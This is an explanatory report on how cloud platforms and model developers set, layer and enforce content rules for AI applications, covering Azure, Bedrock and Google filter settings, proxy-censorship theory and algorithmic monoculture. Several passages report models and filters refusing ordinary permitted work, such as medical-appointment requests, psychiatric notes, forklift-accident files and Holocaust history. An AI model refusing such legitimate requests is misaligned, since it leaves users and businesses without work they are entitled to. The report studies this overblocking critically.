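# How cloud platforms set content rules for the AI applications built on them

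## The supply chain of an AI application and where content rules enter it

Cloud platforms are companies that rent out computing over the internet. The main ones, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, now also rent out AI models through managed model services, which let a customer send text to a model and get an answer back without having to run the model. These services are Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI). Many companies that sell AI products have never trained a model and instead build on one of these services.

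An AI model comes with content rules already set. Someone other than the company whose name is on the product has probably decided which requests the model refuses and how much violence is too much. Cloud platforms may make these decisions for everyone who builds on them, or they may mostly pass on decisions made by model developers and governments. The answer affects whom a company should complain to and whom a legislature should regulate.

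Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, gave the name "algorithmic supply chain" to the arrangement in which several organisations each run their own part of a system and are linked by the data flowing between them. A customer may depend on a big provider for its product to work at all, while the provider hardly needs any one customer. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, call an organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and call the recipient downstream. Many organisations are upstream in some relationships and downstream in others.

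### One request, there and back

Suppose a company runs a chatbot for crime fiction writers, using a model it rents through Bedrock. A user asks for a scene in which one brother stabs another. The request goes first to the company's server, which adds standing instructions, such as to match the style of the manuscript. The server sends the request and instructions to Bedrock, where a classifier may check them before the model writes the scene. A classifier may also check the scene before it goes back through the company's server to the user's screen.

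Four parties have a stake in the chatbot. The application company built it and deals with the user. The cloud platform, here AWS, runs the service. The model developer, which may be Amazon itself or another company such as Anthropic or Mistral, trained the model. The fourth party is the hardware owner, normally the cloud platform, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google have their own data centres and servers.

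The model's developer may play no part in handling requests to the model. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS keeps each developer's models in separate accounts that the developer cannot access. Microsoft divides the work similarly for models from Meta or Mistral. The developer sets the licence terms and the price, while Microsoft hosts the models and processes the data.

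A company can buy Anthropic's Claude models through Microsoft Foundry and pay for them on its Azure bill, but Anthropic operates the service. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two versions, one running on Azure's infrastructure and one on Anthropic's. Only the Anthropic-hosted version includes every Claude model on Foundry. Anthropic reviews content that its safety systems flag, even in the version that runs on Azure, so it may read the prompts of a customer that considers Microsoft its supplier.

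The same cloud company can also appear more than once in the chain. Cobbe and colleagues draw a representative chain in which a single provider supplies infrastructure to one firm's AI service, sells an AI service to another firm, and hosts the finished application. The crime-fiction company probably keeps its website and customer list on a cloud. If it is the same cloud, a dispute about a stabbing scene could cut off the company's access to those as well as the chatbot.

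### Five places where someone else's rule can act

1. Refusals trained into the model. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, so the model's own answer is that it won't write the scene. These refusals differ between model families and even between versions of the same family, according to AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*, a guide for frustrated customers.
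2. Content filters. A filter is a separate classifier that scores a prompt or an answer against a harm taxonomy (a list of kinds of harmful content, with definitions and often levels of severity) and can block it. Microsoft runs such checks in real time on both prompts and answers for the models it sells directly.
3. Usage policies. These are the contract documents that list what customers may not do. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who submits inputs to its products, including customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider and the end users of whatever those customers build.
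4. Abuse monitoring. The platform or the developer looks through customers' traffic for breaches of policy. On Azure, algorithms look for signs of recurring abuse, AI models review a sample of the suspect traffic, and Microsoft employees read some of it if necessary.
5. Suspension. The supplier stops serving the customer. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may cut off one model or the whole of Bedrock, and failing to answer its enquiries is reason enough. Google Cloud can go further and end a customer's access to its cloud services generally.

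Refusals and filters act on single messages, while policies, monitoring and suspension act on the customer, often much later. These mechanisms can also conflict. Anthropic's policy forbids using its models to promote, trivialise or glorify graphic violence, and a stabbing in a novel may or may not do that. The model might write the scene and a filter might block it, or the model might refuse a scene that every written policy allows. AWS admits that the mechanisms cannot distinguish malicious intent from legitimate need, and gives the examples of police analysts reading threats and health workers processing notes from a crisis line.

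A customer may have to follow both the cloud platform's usage policy and the model developer's rules, because the platform's contract can incorporate the developer's rules as pass-through terms. In the other direction, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require customers who buy through a cloud marketplace to follow the marketplace's policies. When a customer runs into a refusal, AWS advises checking the developer's policy first and not spending engineering effort on a model whose developer forbids the use. This is weak evidence that AWS expects the developer's rule to decide whether the use is allowed.

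### Renting machines, renting models, and going elsewhere

All this assumes that the company rents a model. If it instead rents bare machines and installs a model itself, the cloud platform knows much less. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a supplier of computing has billing information and basic technical data about how its customers use the hardware. From these it could probably work out whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing the job takes. Finer details, such as what data went into the training, require direct access to the customer's code and data, and the same must hold for the text of a stabbing scene.

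Heim and colleagues exclude managed model services from their definition of a compute provider, so their fairly reassuring findings about privacy do not carry over to Bedrock or Foundry. A managed model service must process every prompt to answer it, so it can also filter prompts, store them, or have someone read them. A provider that only rents out machines can mostly just switch them off if it objects to a customer's content.

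Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* describes three ways to use a model from its catalogue. A customer can put the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) on dedicated virtual machines that the customer manages. The customer can also call a copy that Microsoft hosts and pay by the token, which is roughly a word or part of a word. Azure's content filter, if switched on, then screens prompts and answers. Or the customer can download a model, run it anywhere, and take responsibility for the data.

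An application builder can also avoid the cloud platform's rules by using the model developer's own interface, but the developer's rules still apply. Anthropic applies the same usage policy to its direct customers, runs its own real-time safeguards, and may throttle, suspend or terminate an account that it suspects of a violation.

Open-weight models offer more freedom. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of access, from models that no outsider can use, through models that outsiders can call or fine-tune over an interface, to open-weight models such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, which people can download and run on their own computers. A company that runs a model on its own hardware has nobody between itself and the model. The model still has its trained refusals unless someone trains them away, and written rules still apply. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient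 for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares the use restrictions on Llama 4, Gemma, DeepSeek, Qwen and Stable Diffusion, all of which prohibit harm or infringement, breaking the law, and deceit. Breaking Llama's rules can end the licence, but Meta would first have to find out, and it cannot see the traffic.

On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, open-weight models accounted for about a third of usage by late 2025, according to *State of AI* (2026). Most of that usage still depends on a host, since requests sent through a routing service generally run on somebody else's machines. Li, He and colleagues (2026) write in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that production users often reach open-weight models as hosted services, and that hosts wrap the same model in different safety measures. In their sample from late 2025,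 23 of 29 providers offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. A company that dislikes one host's filter may well be able to get the same model without it from another host.

### Do the cloud platforms set the policy?

Put strongly, the claim is that cloud platforms are de facto policy setters: whatever Amazon, Microsoft and Google treat as harmful becomes off limits for everybody who builds on them. Cobbe and colleagues come near to this when they describe supply chains consolidating around these three companies, and large clouds acting as gatekeepers to the market for smaller AI firms. Their argument is about control of infrastructure, though, and a claim about content needs more than that. Four things would have to be true:

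1. A few suppliers serve most of the market.
2. Their customers mostly keep the rules that come with the service.
3. The suppliers' rules resemble one another.
4. Leaving a supplier is costly.

If any one of these fails, the claim is much weaker. The crime-fiction company would have a choice if three suppliers had quite different ideas of violence, or if any customer could turn off a strict filter in an afternoon.

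Cen and colleagues used over 13,000 public documents to map the relationships between organisations in the AI industry. In the part of the map that concerns AI models, the best-connected tenth of companies hold about 85 per cent of the relationships. Market figures would measure concentration more directly, because the map counts reported deals rather than sales. The search also started from 36 large model providers, which skews the map towards them. Cen and colleagues expect that revenue figures would show even more concentration. The best-connected organisations include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but also OpenAI and Anthropic, whose prominence is not evidence of concentration among cloud platforms.

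Platform documents show who may change a filter and by how much, but finding out how many customers keep the supplied rules requires usage data or surveys.

Companies' content rules can be compared by the wording of their policies or by what their filters block, and the two comparisons can give opposite results. For example, two companies can prohibit graphic violence in identical words and still block very different scenes. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compares the written terms of five AI companies and finds that four ban harmful content such as bullying or encouragement of suicide, while only three ban sexually explicit material. Experiments compare the filters by giving them the same texts and recording what each one blocks.

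Contracts and engineering work both make it harder to leave a cloud platform. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* notes that, for eligible customers with a Microsoft Enterprise Agreement, spending on Claude counts towards their Azure spending commitment. That gives them a reason to stay. On the engineering side, Li and colleagues found that older versions of models still drew traffic after newer ones had come out. They suggest that a version is hard to replace once it has passed a company's own tests and prompt tuning, though they warn that a snapshot can't prove this. Changing the host but keeping the model should be easier, but hosts differ enough in speed, context length and error handling to change how an application behaves.

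Someone could accept all four points and still argue that model developers or governments write the rules and the clouds only pass them on. The best evidence for this view comes from Amazon. According to the October 2026 edition of AWS's *Data retention*, some developers require human review of customers' prompts and answers as a condition of access to their models. The requirement covers Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which customers normally cannot use without agreeing to it. AWS reviews the text and does not pass it to Anthropic, but Anthropic decides which customers may be exempt. AWS does no such review where the developer does not require it, which is hard to explain if AWS is imposing its own idea of harm.

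This condition has already changed once. Under the June 2026 edition of AWS's *Data retention*, customers of Fable 5 had to let AWS share their prompts with Anthropic. Anthropic now requires AWS to look at the traffic instead, so the developer's terms are evidently not fixed, and a large platform may have some say in them.

The clearest example of a content rule that comes from governments rather than from the cloud platform concerns child sexual abuse material. Heim and colleagues list the laws on detecting and reporting it among compute providers' existing duties. AWS scans images on Bedrock for it and may report what it finds to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

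Still, a platform that enforces another company's vague rule comes close to making the rule itself, because it has to decide what the rule means. For example, someone has to judge whether a scene in a novel violates Anthropic's ban on glorifying graphic violence. If an AWS reviewer does this, the crime-fiction company is subject to AWS's interpretation of "glorify", even though the rule is Anthropic's. The same is true of Azure, where Microsoft's own employees do the human review and Microsoft does not share the prompts with OpenAI. Contracts and statutes can show who wrote a rule and who has the right to enforce it, but finding out who decides in practice requires looking at actual suspensions and who objected first.

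## Theory: why a few suppliers' rules might become everyone's

Lawyers who study online speech have reasons to expect a cloud platform to interpret "glorify" in a way that restricts the crime-fiction company, even though the company is a paying customer. Their arguments predate these AI services. Computer scientists have a separate concern about what happens when many companies make decisions with the same software.

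### A customer not worth a lawyer

*Censorship by Proxy* (Kreimer, 2006) describes how governments had trouble punishing speakers who were anonymous, abroad or too numerous, so they pressured the internet providers, web hosts and search engines that carried the speech. Kreimer calls this proxy censorship.

An intermediary makes a good proxy because it loses little by giving in. A penalty, or even an annoyed official, can easily cost it more than one more customer brings in. Dropping a website is almost always cheaper than paying a lawyer to defend it. The host loses only its fee, while the site's owner loses everything the site earns. Companies further up the chain, which never deal with the speaker, have even less reason to defend the site.

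Kreimer's example is Pennsylvania, where the state asked internet providers to block about 400 web addresses that it said carried child pornography. In all but one case the providers complied without waiting for a court order. The attorney general then more or less accused the holdout of abetting paedophilia in a press release. Because precise blocking was harder than crude blocking, the providers also cut off around 1.2 million innocent websites.

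A company that depends on a cautious supplier will censor itself if that costs less than finding a less cautious one, so one supplier's caution can spread to everyone downstream. *Upstream Providers*, a page by the American digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), describes would-be censors who meet resistance from one company and then try that company's supplier. If the crime-fiction company ignores a complaint about its stabbing scenes, the complainant can write to AWS.

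*Free Speech Is a Triangle* (Balkin, 2018) describes the regulation of speech as a triangle of governments, speakers and private infrastructure, which ranges from web hosts to payment systems. Governments that once threatened speakers now also threaten infrastructure companies with fines if they don't block other people's speech, which Balkin calls collateral censorship. He expects companies to over-block, because liability for strangers' words would cost them more than losing a few speakers. A newspaper is also liable for its reporters' words, but it has a stake in defending them. Blocking also reverses the usual burden, because the speaker has to wait for the company's permission, without a hearing or a judge. American constitutional law may not help speakers. In *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment*, Balkin (2023) expects it to favour digital companies over their users when their interests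 in speech conflict.

The theory fits AI platforms imperfectly. Kreimer's hosts earned little from any one site, whereas a large company can be worth a great deal to a cloud platform. His argument therefore gives AWS a reason to drop a hobbyist, but perhaps only to contact a bank about the problem. The stabbing scene is also written by a model on the platform's own machines, which makes the platform look more like Balkin's newspaper than his web host. But AWS doesn't care about the scene as a newspaper cares about what it publishes, and it could still take a good deal of blame for it. If anything, that gives AWS a stronger reason to block the scene.

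Private businesses can also pressure a company to restrict speech. A company that sells to a broad public may not want to be associated with controversial speech, and its advertisers or corporate affiliates can press it to act even when they have no influence over the speaker. Yahoo closed its user-created chat rooms in 2005 after major advertisers pulled out over apparent child-sex content. A cloud platform that sells to hospitals and schools has a similar reason to worry about being associated with even one notorious chatbot.

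### Why customers might keep the settings they are given

Over-blocking hurts the supplier only if customers notice and react. Kreimer gives the example of Google's image search in the mid-2000s, which applied a "moderate" filter by default that users could discover only by opening the preferences page. A search for "sex" returned 1.7 million results with the filter off and 1.12 million with it on. Kreimer thinks an internet provider that blocked all pornography might lose many customers, while one that quietly failed to connect to a third of it might not.

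Somebody using a downstream application has even less control over the setting. The novelist whose scene disappears has to complain to the crime-fiction company, which has to work out that a filter was responsible and then raise it with AWS. The company's staff may also prefer to keep the default, which nobody has to justify. If they loosen the filter and a vile scene ends up in the newspapers, someone has to explain the decision.

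This theory is plausible, but there is very little measurement to support it. People searching for pictures paid nothing and had no reason to read the preferences page. But a company that builds a product on Bedrock employs engineers who read documentation, and they will notice if a filter keeps breaking the product.

### Ten applications and one filter

Suppliers' rules could do harm by being the same for everyone, even if they were no stricter than anyone would choose. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm.

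Suppose ten applications each wrongly block 5 per cent of acceptable requests, and a user tries the same acceptable request on all ten. If the applications use n different filters between them, and the filters err independently, the chance that all ten block the request is 0.05ⁿ.

| Different filters among the ten applications | Requests that all ten refuse | Requests that at least one refuses |
|---|---|---|
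| Ten | 0.05¹⁰, about 1 in 10 trillion | 40% |
| Three | 0.05³ = 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000 | 14% |
| One | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 5% |

Each application blocks 5 per cent of requests in every row, so a test of any single application would show no difference. With ten independent filters, at least one application blocks two requests in five, but almost everyone can get an answer by trying another. With one shared filter, every application blocks the same one request in 20. If those requests usually come from crime writers or nurses, the average hides how much more often these groups are blocked.

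*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this effect in automated decisions about people. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A score of 1 means that these shared failures are no more common than chance would produce. In the example, one shared filter scores 0.05 ÷ 0.05¹⁰, or 512 billion, mainly because the independent figure shrinks so fast as systems are added.

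One hypothesis is that systems built from shared components fail the same people, even if the systems are not identical. In experiments with credit and census data, models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on different records from the same source. The effect was larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss it.

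Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects on how much models' failures overlapped. On photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch had more failures in common than models built on a shared one, the reverse of what Bommasani and colleagues had predicted. On text, including a hate-speech dataset, failures overlapped most when the shared model stayed frozen and only a simple classifier on top of it was new. The frozen case resembles a company that rents a model and filter without changing either, so customising them might reduce the overlap. These 2022 experiments used small models, though, so they are weak evidence for that.

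Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even when it is more accurate than the evaluators it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second-ranked candidate. A separate evaluator would assess the remaining candidates independently, which can help more than the algorithm's extra accuracy.

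The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the evaluators. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own evaluator. At some higher level of accuracy, the firm is indifferent between the algorithm and its evaluator. At that level, it would be better off if both firms used evaluators, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than that, each firm will choose it whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither had it.

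The theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, a firm must do better when a less accurate rival picks first. If both hold, then for any quality of evaluator there is an accurate shared algorithm that does harm, though many others are harmless.

The loss arises because the firms want to hire the same people, and only one firm can hire each person. Content filters involve no such rivalry, since one application can allow the stabbing scene without forcing another to refuse it. The theorem shows that sensible individual choices can produce a bad collective result, but it does not prove that shared filters produce one.

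Even for hiring, the danger may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in one such market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026), the latter of whom co-wrote the theorem, go through the objections one by one. On exclusion, they argue that the number of jobs is fixed, so if ten firms have ten vacancies, ten people get jobs whether the firms use one algorithm or ten.

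This answer suits hiring but applies poorly to content filters. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that a shared algorithm excludes more people if every firm takes anyone who scores above a fixed mark. A content filter with a severity threshold works the same way, because it has no quota of acceptable requests to fill.

Their other replies apply better to content rules. One algorithm is easier to check for bias than ten interacting ones, and a company can gain by serving people whom everyone else's algorithm overlooks. They take more seriously the objection that learning stops in a monoculture. They prove that if everyone picks what looks best so far, people in separate groups are more likely, over a long enough time, to find the better of two options than people who all share the same information. Similarly, if every supplier blocks a kind of request, we might never find out whether allowing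 it would have done harm.

### How alike are different models' mistakes?

The bottom row of the table is too pessimistic because Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not all run the same filter. The top row is much too optimistic, since developers train on overlapping text and use similar methods, and some requests are hard for any classifier. For example, a nurse's question about a fatal dose looks a lot like a poisoner's. Recent work on language models gives some idea of where the truth lies between the two rows, but the models were answering questions or grading answers, which is only roughly comparable to filtering.

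Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. But a filter can be wrong about an acceptable request only by blocking it, so the relevant measure for filters is whether they fail on the same requests.

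Their hiring simulation is closer to that. Twenty firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the rankings were independent, 0.75²⁰ of the applicants, or 0.3 per cent, would get no interview anywhere. If all the firms shared one ranking, 75 per cent would get none. In the simulation, about 20 per cent got none. Some firms will have drawn the same model by chance, but that explains only a little of the difference between 0.3 and 20 per cent.

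*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) offers a similar comparison. On 1.6 per cent of the questions, all fifteen models tested were wrong. Even if each model had been wrong half the time, with independent errors all fifteen would have been wrong on only about 0.003 per cent of the questions.

Models that grade other models' answers do a job somewhat like a content filter's. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.24 between the errors of different models in one group of such judges, and choosing judges from different model families did not reliably make their errors more independent. If two filters each wrongly blocked 5 per cent of acceptable requests and their errors had that correlation, both would block the same 1.4 per cent of acceptable requests (0.05² + 0.24 × 0.05 × 0.95). This overlap would be 0.25 per cent if their errors were independent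 and 5 per cent if the filters were identical.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Those figures probably overstate how similar the models are, because when something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters miss in the same direction, even if they have nothing else in common.

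### The case for a few suppliers' rules

Kreimer reports an opposing view, held by the legal scholars Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner among others, that the market will restrain over-blocking. They argue that customers can leave a provider that blocks too much, and that a provider can charge risky customers more instead of dropping them. Kreimer accepts that a very clumsy filter would drive people away. He doubts the rest of the argument, because customers often can't see the blocking and can't choose freedom from censorship separately from price and reliability.

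His doubts apply less to companies that rent AI models, because they can test a filter before they buy and can often get the same open-weight model from another host. But the filter and the model still come together, so the crime-fiction company might accept an overly strict filter because the model writes well.

Sharing also gives small companies expertise they could not afford alone. A three-person company with a chatbot is unlikely to write a decent harm taxonomy and train a classifier that works in a dozen languages. Bommasani and colleagues worry about sharing but acknowledge that it spreads costs. The table holds the error rate at 5 per cent throughout, which makes the shared filter look worse than it should if the alternative is ten amateur filters with error rates of 15 per cent.

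By the same arithmetic, uniformity is better when the requests are harmful. Suppose each filter misses 5 per cent of them. Someone who tries ten independent filters will get through at least one 40 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a single shared filter. The drawback is that any wording that gets past the shared filter works everywhere the filter is used.

Heim and colleagues want governments to deliberately use intermediaries. They point out that airlines already check passengers' identities and refuse boarding, and that banks keep records and block illicit payments. Compute providers could similarly support AI regulation by securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and refusing service to those who break the rules. Heim and colleagues stress that many countries would have to take part, or AI work would move to wherever oversight was weakest.

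This is much the same mechanism that alarms Kreimer, but Heim and colleagues think it can respect privacy if governments aim it narrowly. Their proposal doesn't cover managed model services, though a footnote suggests that the same powers could help if governments wanted to regulate those too. It targets the few customers with enormous computing jobs and relies heavily on quantities a provider can measure. Kreimer expects over-blocking where it takes a lot of work to tell permitted speech from forbidden speech. Counting processor hours takes far less work than deciding whether a stabbing scene glorifies violence, so the case for having compute providers act as regulators doesn't automatically support having cloud platforms judge content.

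### What each theory predicts

If Kreimer and Balkin are right, suppliers' rules are likely to reach well beyond what the law forbids. Suppliers will probably give in to complaints quickly and seldom go to court for a customer, and small customers will probably fare worse than big ones. New restrictions will tend to follow official threats or bad publicity. If defaults matter as much as Kreimer's example suggests, most customers will leave the filter as supplied even when they could change it in a minute.

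In a monoculture, applications that share a filter should refuse the same acceptable requests far more often than their separate error rates would predict, whether the rules are strict or lenient. Switching to an application with a different filter should help a user whose request was wrongly refused, but less than it would if the filters were independent.

Competition should produce visible differences between suppliers, as customers leave the strict ones and those suppliers relax their settings or grant exceptions to keep them. If uniform rules leave abusers with fewer places to go, a customer banned by one cloud platform should have trouble finding another. If banned customers can quickly move to another platform, uniform rules lack one of their main benefits.

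## Built-in content filters: categories, thresholds and who may change them

The three platforms have different default filter settings. Azure blocks anything it rates as moderately severe or worse. Google Cloud turns the adjustable filters off by default for its recent Gemini models. On AWS, Bedrock's filtering tool does nothing until the customer sets it up. Google and AWS mostly let customers decide whether to remove a filter, while Azure customers need Microsoft's approval.

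| | Azure | Google Cloud (Gemini models) | AWS (Bedrock Guardrails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main categories | Hate and fairness, sexual, violence, self-harm | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit, dangerous content | Hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct, prompt attacks |
| What the filter scores | Severity | Probability and severity | Confidence that the content is harmful |
| Default | Blocks medium and high severity in prompts and answers | Off from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards | No guardrail |
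| What any customer can change | The severity threshold for each category | The threshold for each category, including off | The strength of each filter, and whether to have a guardrail at all |
| What the customer cannot change alone | Switching a category off needs Microsoft's approval | Filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal data always stay on | Nothing, unless the customer's own administrators impose a guardrail |

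### Azure's four categories

Azure runs each prompt and each answer through classifiers for hate and fairness, sexual content, violence and self-harm. In each category the classifiers rate the text safe, low, medium or high, and Azure never blocks text rated safe. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the default threshold is medium for all four categories, so Azure blocks text rated medium or high and allows text rated low.

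In Microsoft's examples for violence, a claim that physical punishment does children no harm is rated low, advice to travel to another city and shoot a stranger is medium, and a plan to threaten a hospital with explosives is high. The crime-fiction company's stabbing scene would probably be rated low, which covers fiction that shows graphic violence without glorifying it. But medium includes texts that "depict perpetrators in a positive light", so the default filter might block a novelist's sympathetic portrayal of the murderer.

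When Azure blocks a prompt, the customer's software gets an error message. When it blocks an answer, the software usually gets no text, only a marker showing that the filter stopped it. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that some applications display text as the model writes it, so their users may read several sentences before the answer breaks off.

A polite apology probably comes from the model rather than the content filter. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, complained that Azure still refused harmless requests about medical appointments at the loosest filter setting. The reply began "I'm sorry", which is how models refuse, so changing the filter would not help.

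If the filter is down or too slow, Azure completes the request without it and adds a notice to the response. Failing the request instead would keep out more harmful content, but Microsoft evidently prefers some unfiltered traffic to having its customers' products stop working.

The filter covers the models that Microsoft sells directly, except audio models such as Whisper. *Clarification Need* (Meyer, 2026), a customer's question, cites Microsoft's documentation as excluding Claude from that group. A company that switches from an OpenAI model to Claude within Foundry may therefore lose this filter.

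### Who may switch Azure's filter off

Any Azure customer can change the threshold for each category, separately for prompts and answers. The crime-fiction company could set violence to high, so that Azure blocks only the most severe violence, and leave sexual content at medium. It could not remove either control, because Microsoft lets only approved managed customers delete any of the four harm controls.

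Customers also need Microsoft's approval to use a filter that labels content without blocking it. But any customer may switch off the detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules.

Managed customers are those who work with a Microsoft account team. In December 2025, only they could apply for full control of the filters, and Microsoft stated that nobody else could become a managed customer at that time. By June 2026, Microsoft had widened its wording slightly to offer approval to customers with an account team "or under an eligible program". This route may not have been new, since in July 2025 Microsoft was already inviting unmanaged customers to submit the form and promising to contact them about any chance to join an eligibility programme.

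Small companies still seem to have trouble getting approved. Bell (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, describes a startup that handles sensitive material and had already loosened its filters as far as Azure allowed. Azure blocked one of its prompts, and blocked it again after the company redacted everything that could be misread. In May 2026 Bell reported that Microsoft had rejected the startup's application, giving the reason as "Unmanaged" and adding that it was not accepting applications for managed status.

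Belonging to a Microsoft programme does not guarantee permission to turn the filter off. In *Managed customers*, Hussein (2025) reports having a sponsored account through Microsoft for Startups, and believing that it came with a customer manager, but getting the same one-word rejection. Hussein wanted the filter off because answers took 50 seconds to begin, and had no complaint about blocked content.

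These few accounts come from the customers themselves, but they fit the written rule. A small company can apply for approval, but only a certain kind of customer gets it, and there is no way to apply to become one.

Some of the organizations affected have an obvious need for an exception. Garcia Munoz was helping a non-profit build chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, and could find no way to apply for one (*Configuring content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, 2024). In November 2025 a developer of dictation software for doctors wrote on Microsoft's forum that Azure kept blocking psychiatric notes such as "no self-injury intentions". The developer had loosened the filters and asked for an exception.

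Kreimer's theory predicts that small customers will fare worse than big ones, and they do under Azure's rule, though perhaps for a different reason. Microsoft may have nobody assigned to review a small customer's case, rather than having decided that psychiatric notes are too risky to defend.

Microsoft is less strict with its own assistant for office workers, Copilot Chat. An organisation's administrator can let staff switch off harmful content protection for a conversation, and Microsoft lists law enforcement, investigations, legal review and content moderation as reasons to do so. A police force could therefore have Copilot summarise a violent case file, while a startup building a similar tool for the police on Azure might not get permission to turn off the filters. Microsoft may think this is safer in Copilot because its users are the staff of a known organisation, whereas an application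 on Azure may serve anybody.

### Labels that run backwards

A customer who wants to loosen Azure's filter needs a higher threshold, but Microsoft describes the settings the wrong way round. It explains that the low threshold flags everything of low severity and above, but calls this the "least restrictive" setting. It calls the high threshold, which flags only the most severe content, the "most restrictive". Microsoft's overview of its guardrails has the same mistake, and in its set-up guidance Microsoft advises customers to "start restrictive" by choosing higher thresholds.

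This may have misled at least one customer. JDA (2026) wrote *Azure AI Foundry Agent* on behalf of a forensic engineering firm whose chatbot searched its case files. Azure blocked factual descriptions of forklift accidents as violence, although the firm had set every category to "LOW". If "LOW" was the severity threshold, the firm had chosen the strictest setting available. But the firm may have meant "Lowest blocking", an option in Azure's portal that is the loosest setting.

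The Microsoft moderator who replied told the firm that the blocking was expected and that there was no public application form, although Microsoft's documentation links to one.

Microsoft's pages also give conflicting default thresholds for image models. The page on its model catalogue lists the default as low, while the page on default policies lists it as medium. A low threshold would block a good deal more than a medium one.

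### A history museum's chatbot

By default, Azure blocks text rated medium severity for violence. Microsoft's definitions give that rating to historical references to genocide and the Holocaust "without endorsement or glorification". Taken literally, these definitions would prevent a history museum's chatbot from discussing the Holocaust if it ran on Azure with the default settings.

A visitor who asks how many people the Nazis murdered at Treblinka gets an error because the question refers to genocide. Another visitor asks what happened in a certain Polish town in 1942. That question contains nothing violent, so it reaches the model, but Azure blocks a truthful answer because it mentions the killings. If the chatbot displays its answers as the model writes them, the visitor might read about the town's market and synagogue before the text stops at the deportations.

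The museum can raise its violence threshold to high without approval. The filter would then pass all medium-severity content, which includes threats, bullying and instructions for attacking people as well as history. Microsoft's own example about shooting a stranger would get through, although the model might still refuse to write such a thing.

The museum can limit the damage by raising the threshold only for violence. Microsoft classes Holocaust denial as medium-severity hate, so leaving the hate threshold at medium would keep denial blocked. That setting might also block answers that quote a denier to refute him. Raising the violence threshold only for answers would not work, because the filter would still block the question about Treblinka.

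Even at the high threshold, the filter blocks part of the subject. Microsoft's definition of high-severity violence includes content that "references forced labor" or forced medical procedures, and makes no exception there for history. Azure would therefore still block an answer about slave labour at Auschwitz, or about the medical experiments on its prisoners. The problem would be even worse for a museum of slavery. To cover these subjects, either museum would have to switch off the violence filter, which requires Microsoft's approval.

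The definitions for images have similar problems. Historical photographs of emancipation are rated safe in the hate category, but images of enslavement are rated medium in the violence category, as are images of genocide and mass killings "in historical, educational settings". Images of death in a historical setting are rated low, so a visitor might be able to upload a picture of a king's deathbed but not one of a massacre.

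All this follows from the written definitions, and the classifier may behave differently. Even by those definitions, the question about Treblinka could be safe or medium, because the safe level also covers violent terms used in the context of history or education. Microsoft advises customers who get an unexpected rating to check whether educational or historical context is missing, which suggests that context can lower a rating. The museum would have to test this with its own questions. If the firm in the forklift case really did use the loosest setting, customers may not be able to rely on a factual tone.

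### Google's filters, now off by default

Google's adjustable filters cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, which it defines as content that promotes or enables access to harmful goods, services and activities. They have no separate category for violence, so a stabbing scene or a factual account of Treblinka would probably fit none of the four.

Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes two scores for each category, both between 0 and 1. The probability score reflects how likely the answer is to belong in the category, and the severity score reflects how harmful it might be. Google sorts each score into negligible, low, medium or high. A mild insult can score high on probability but low on severity, while an ambiguous sentence can do the reverse. With the standard method, the filter blocks an answer if either score reaches the customer's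 threshold. Customers can also choose to use probability alone.

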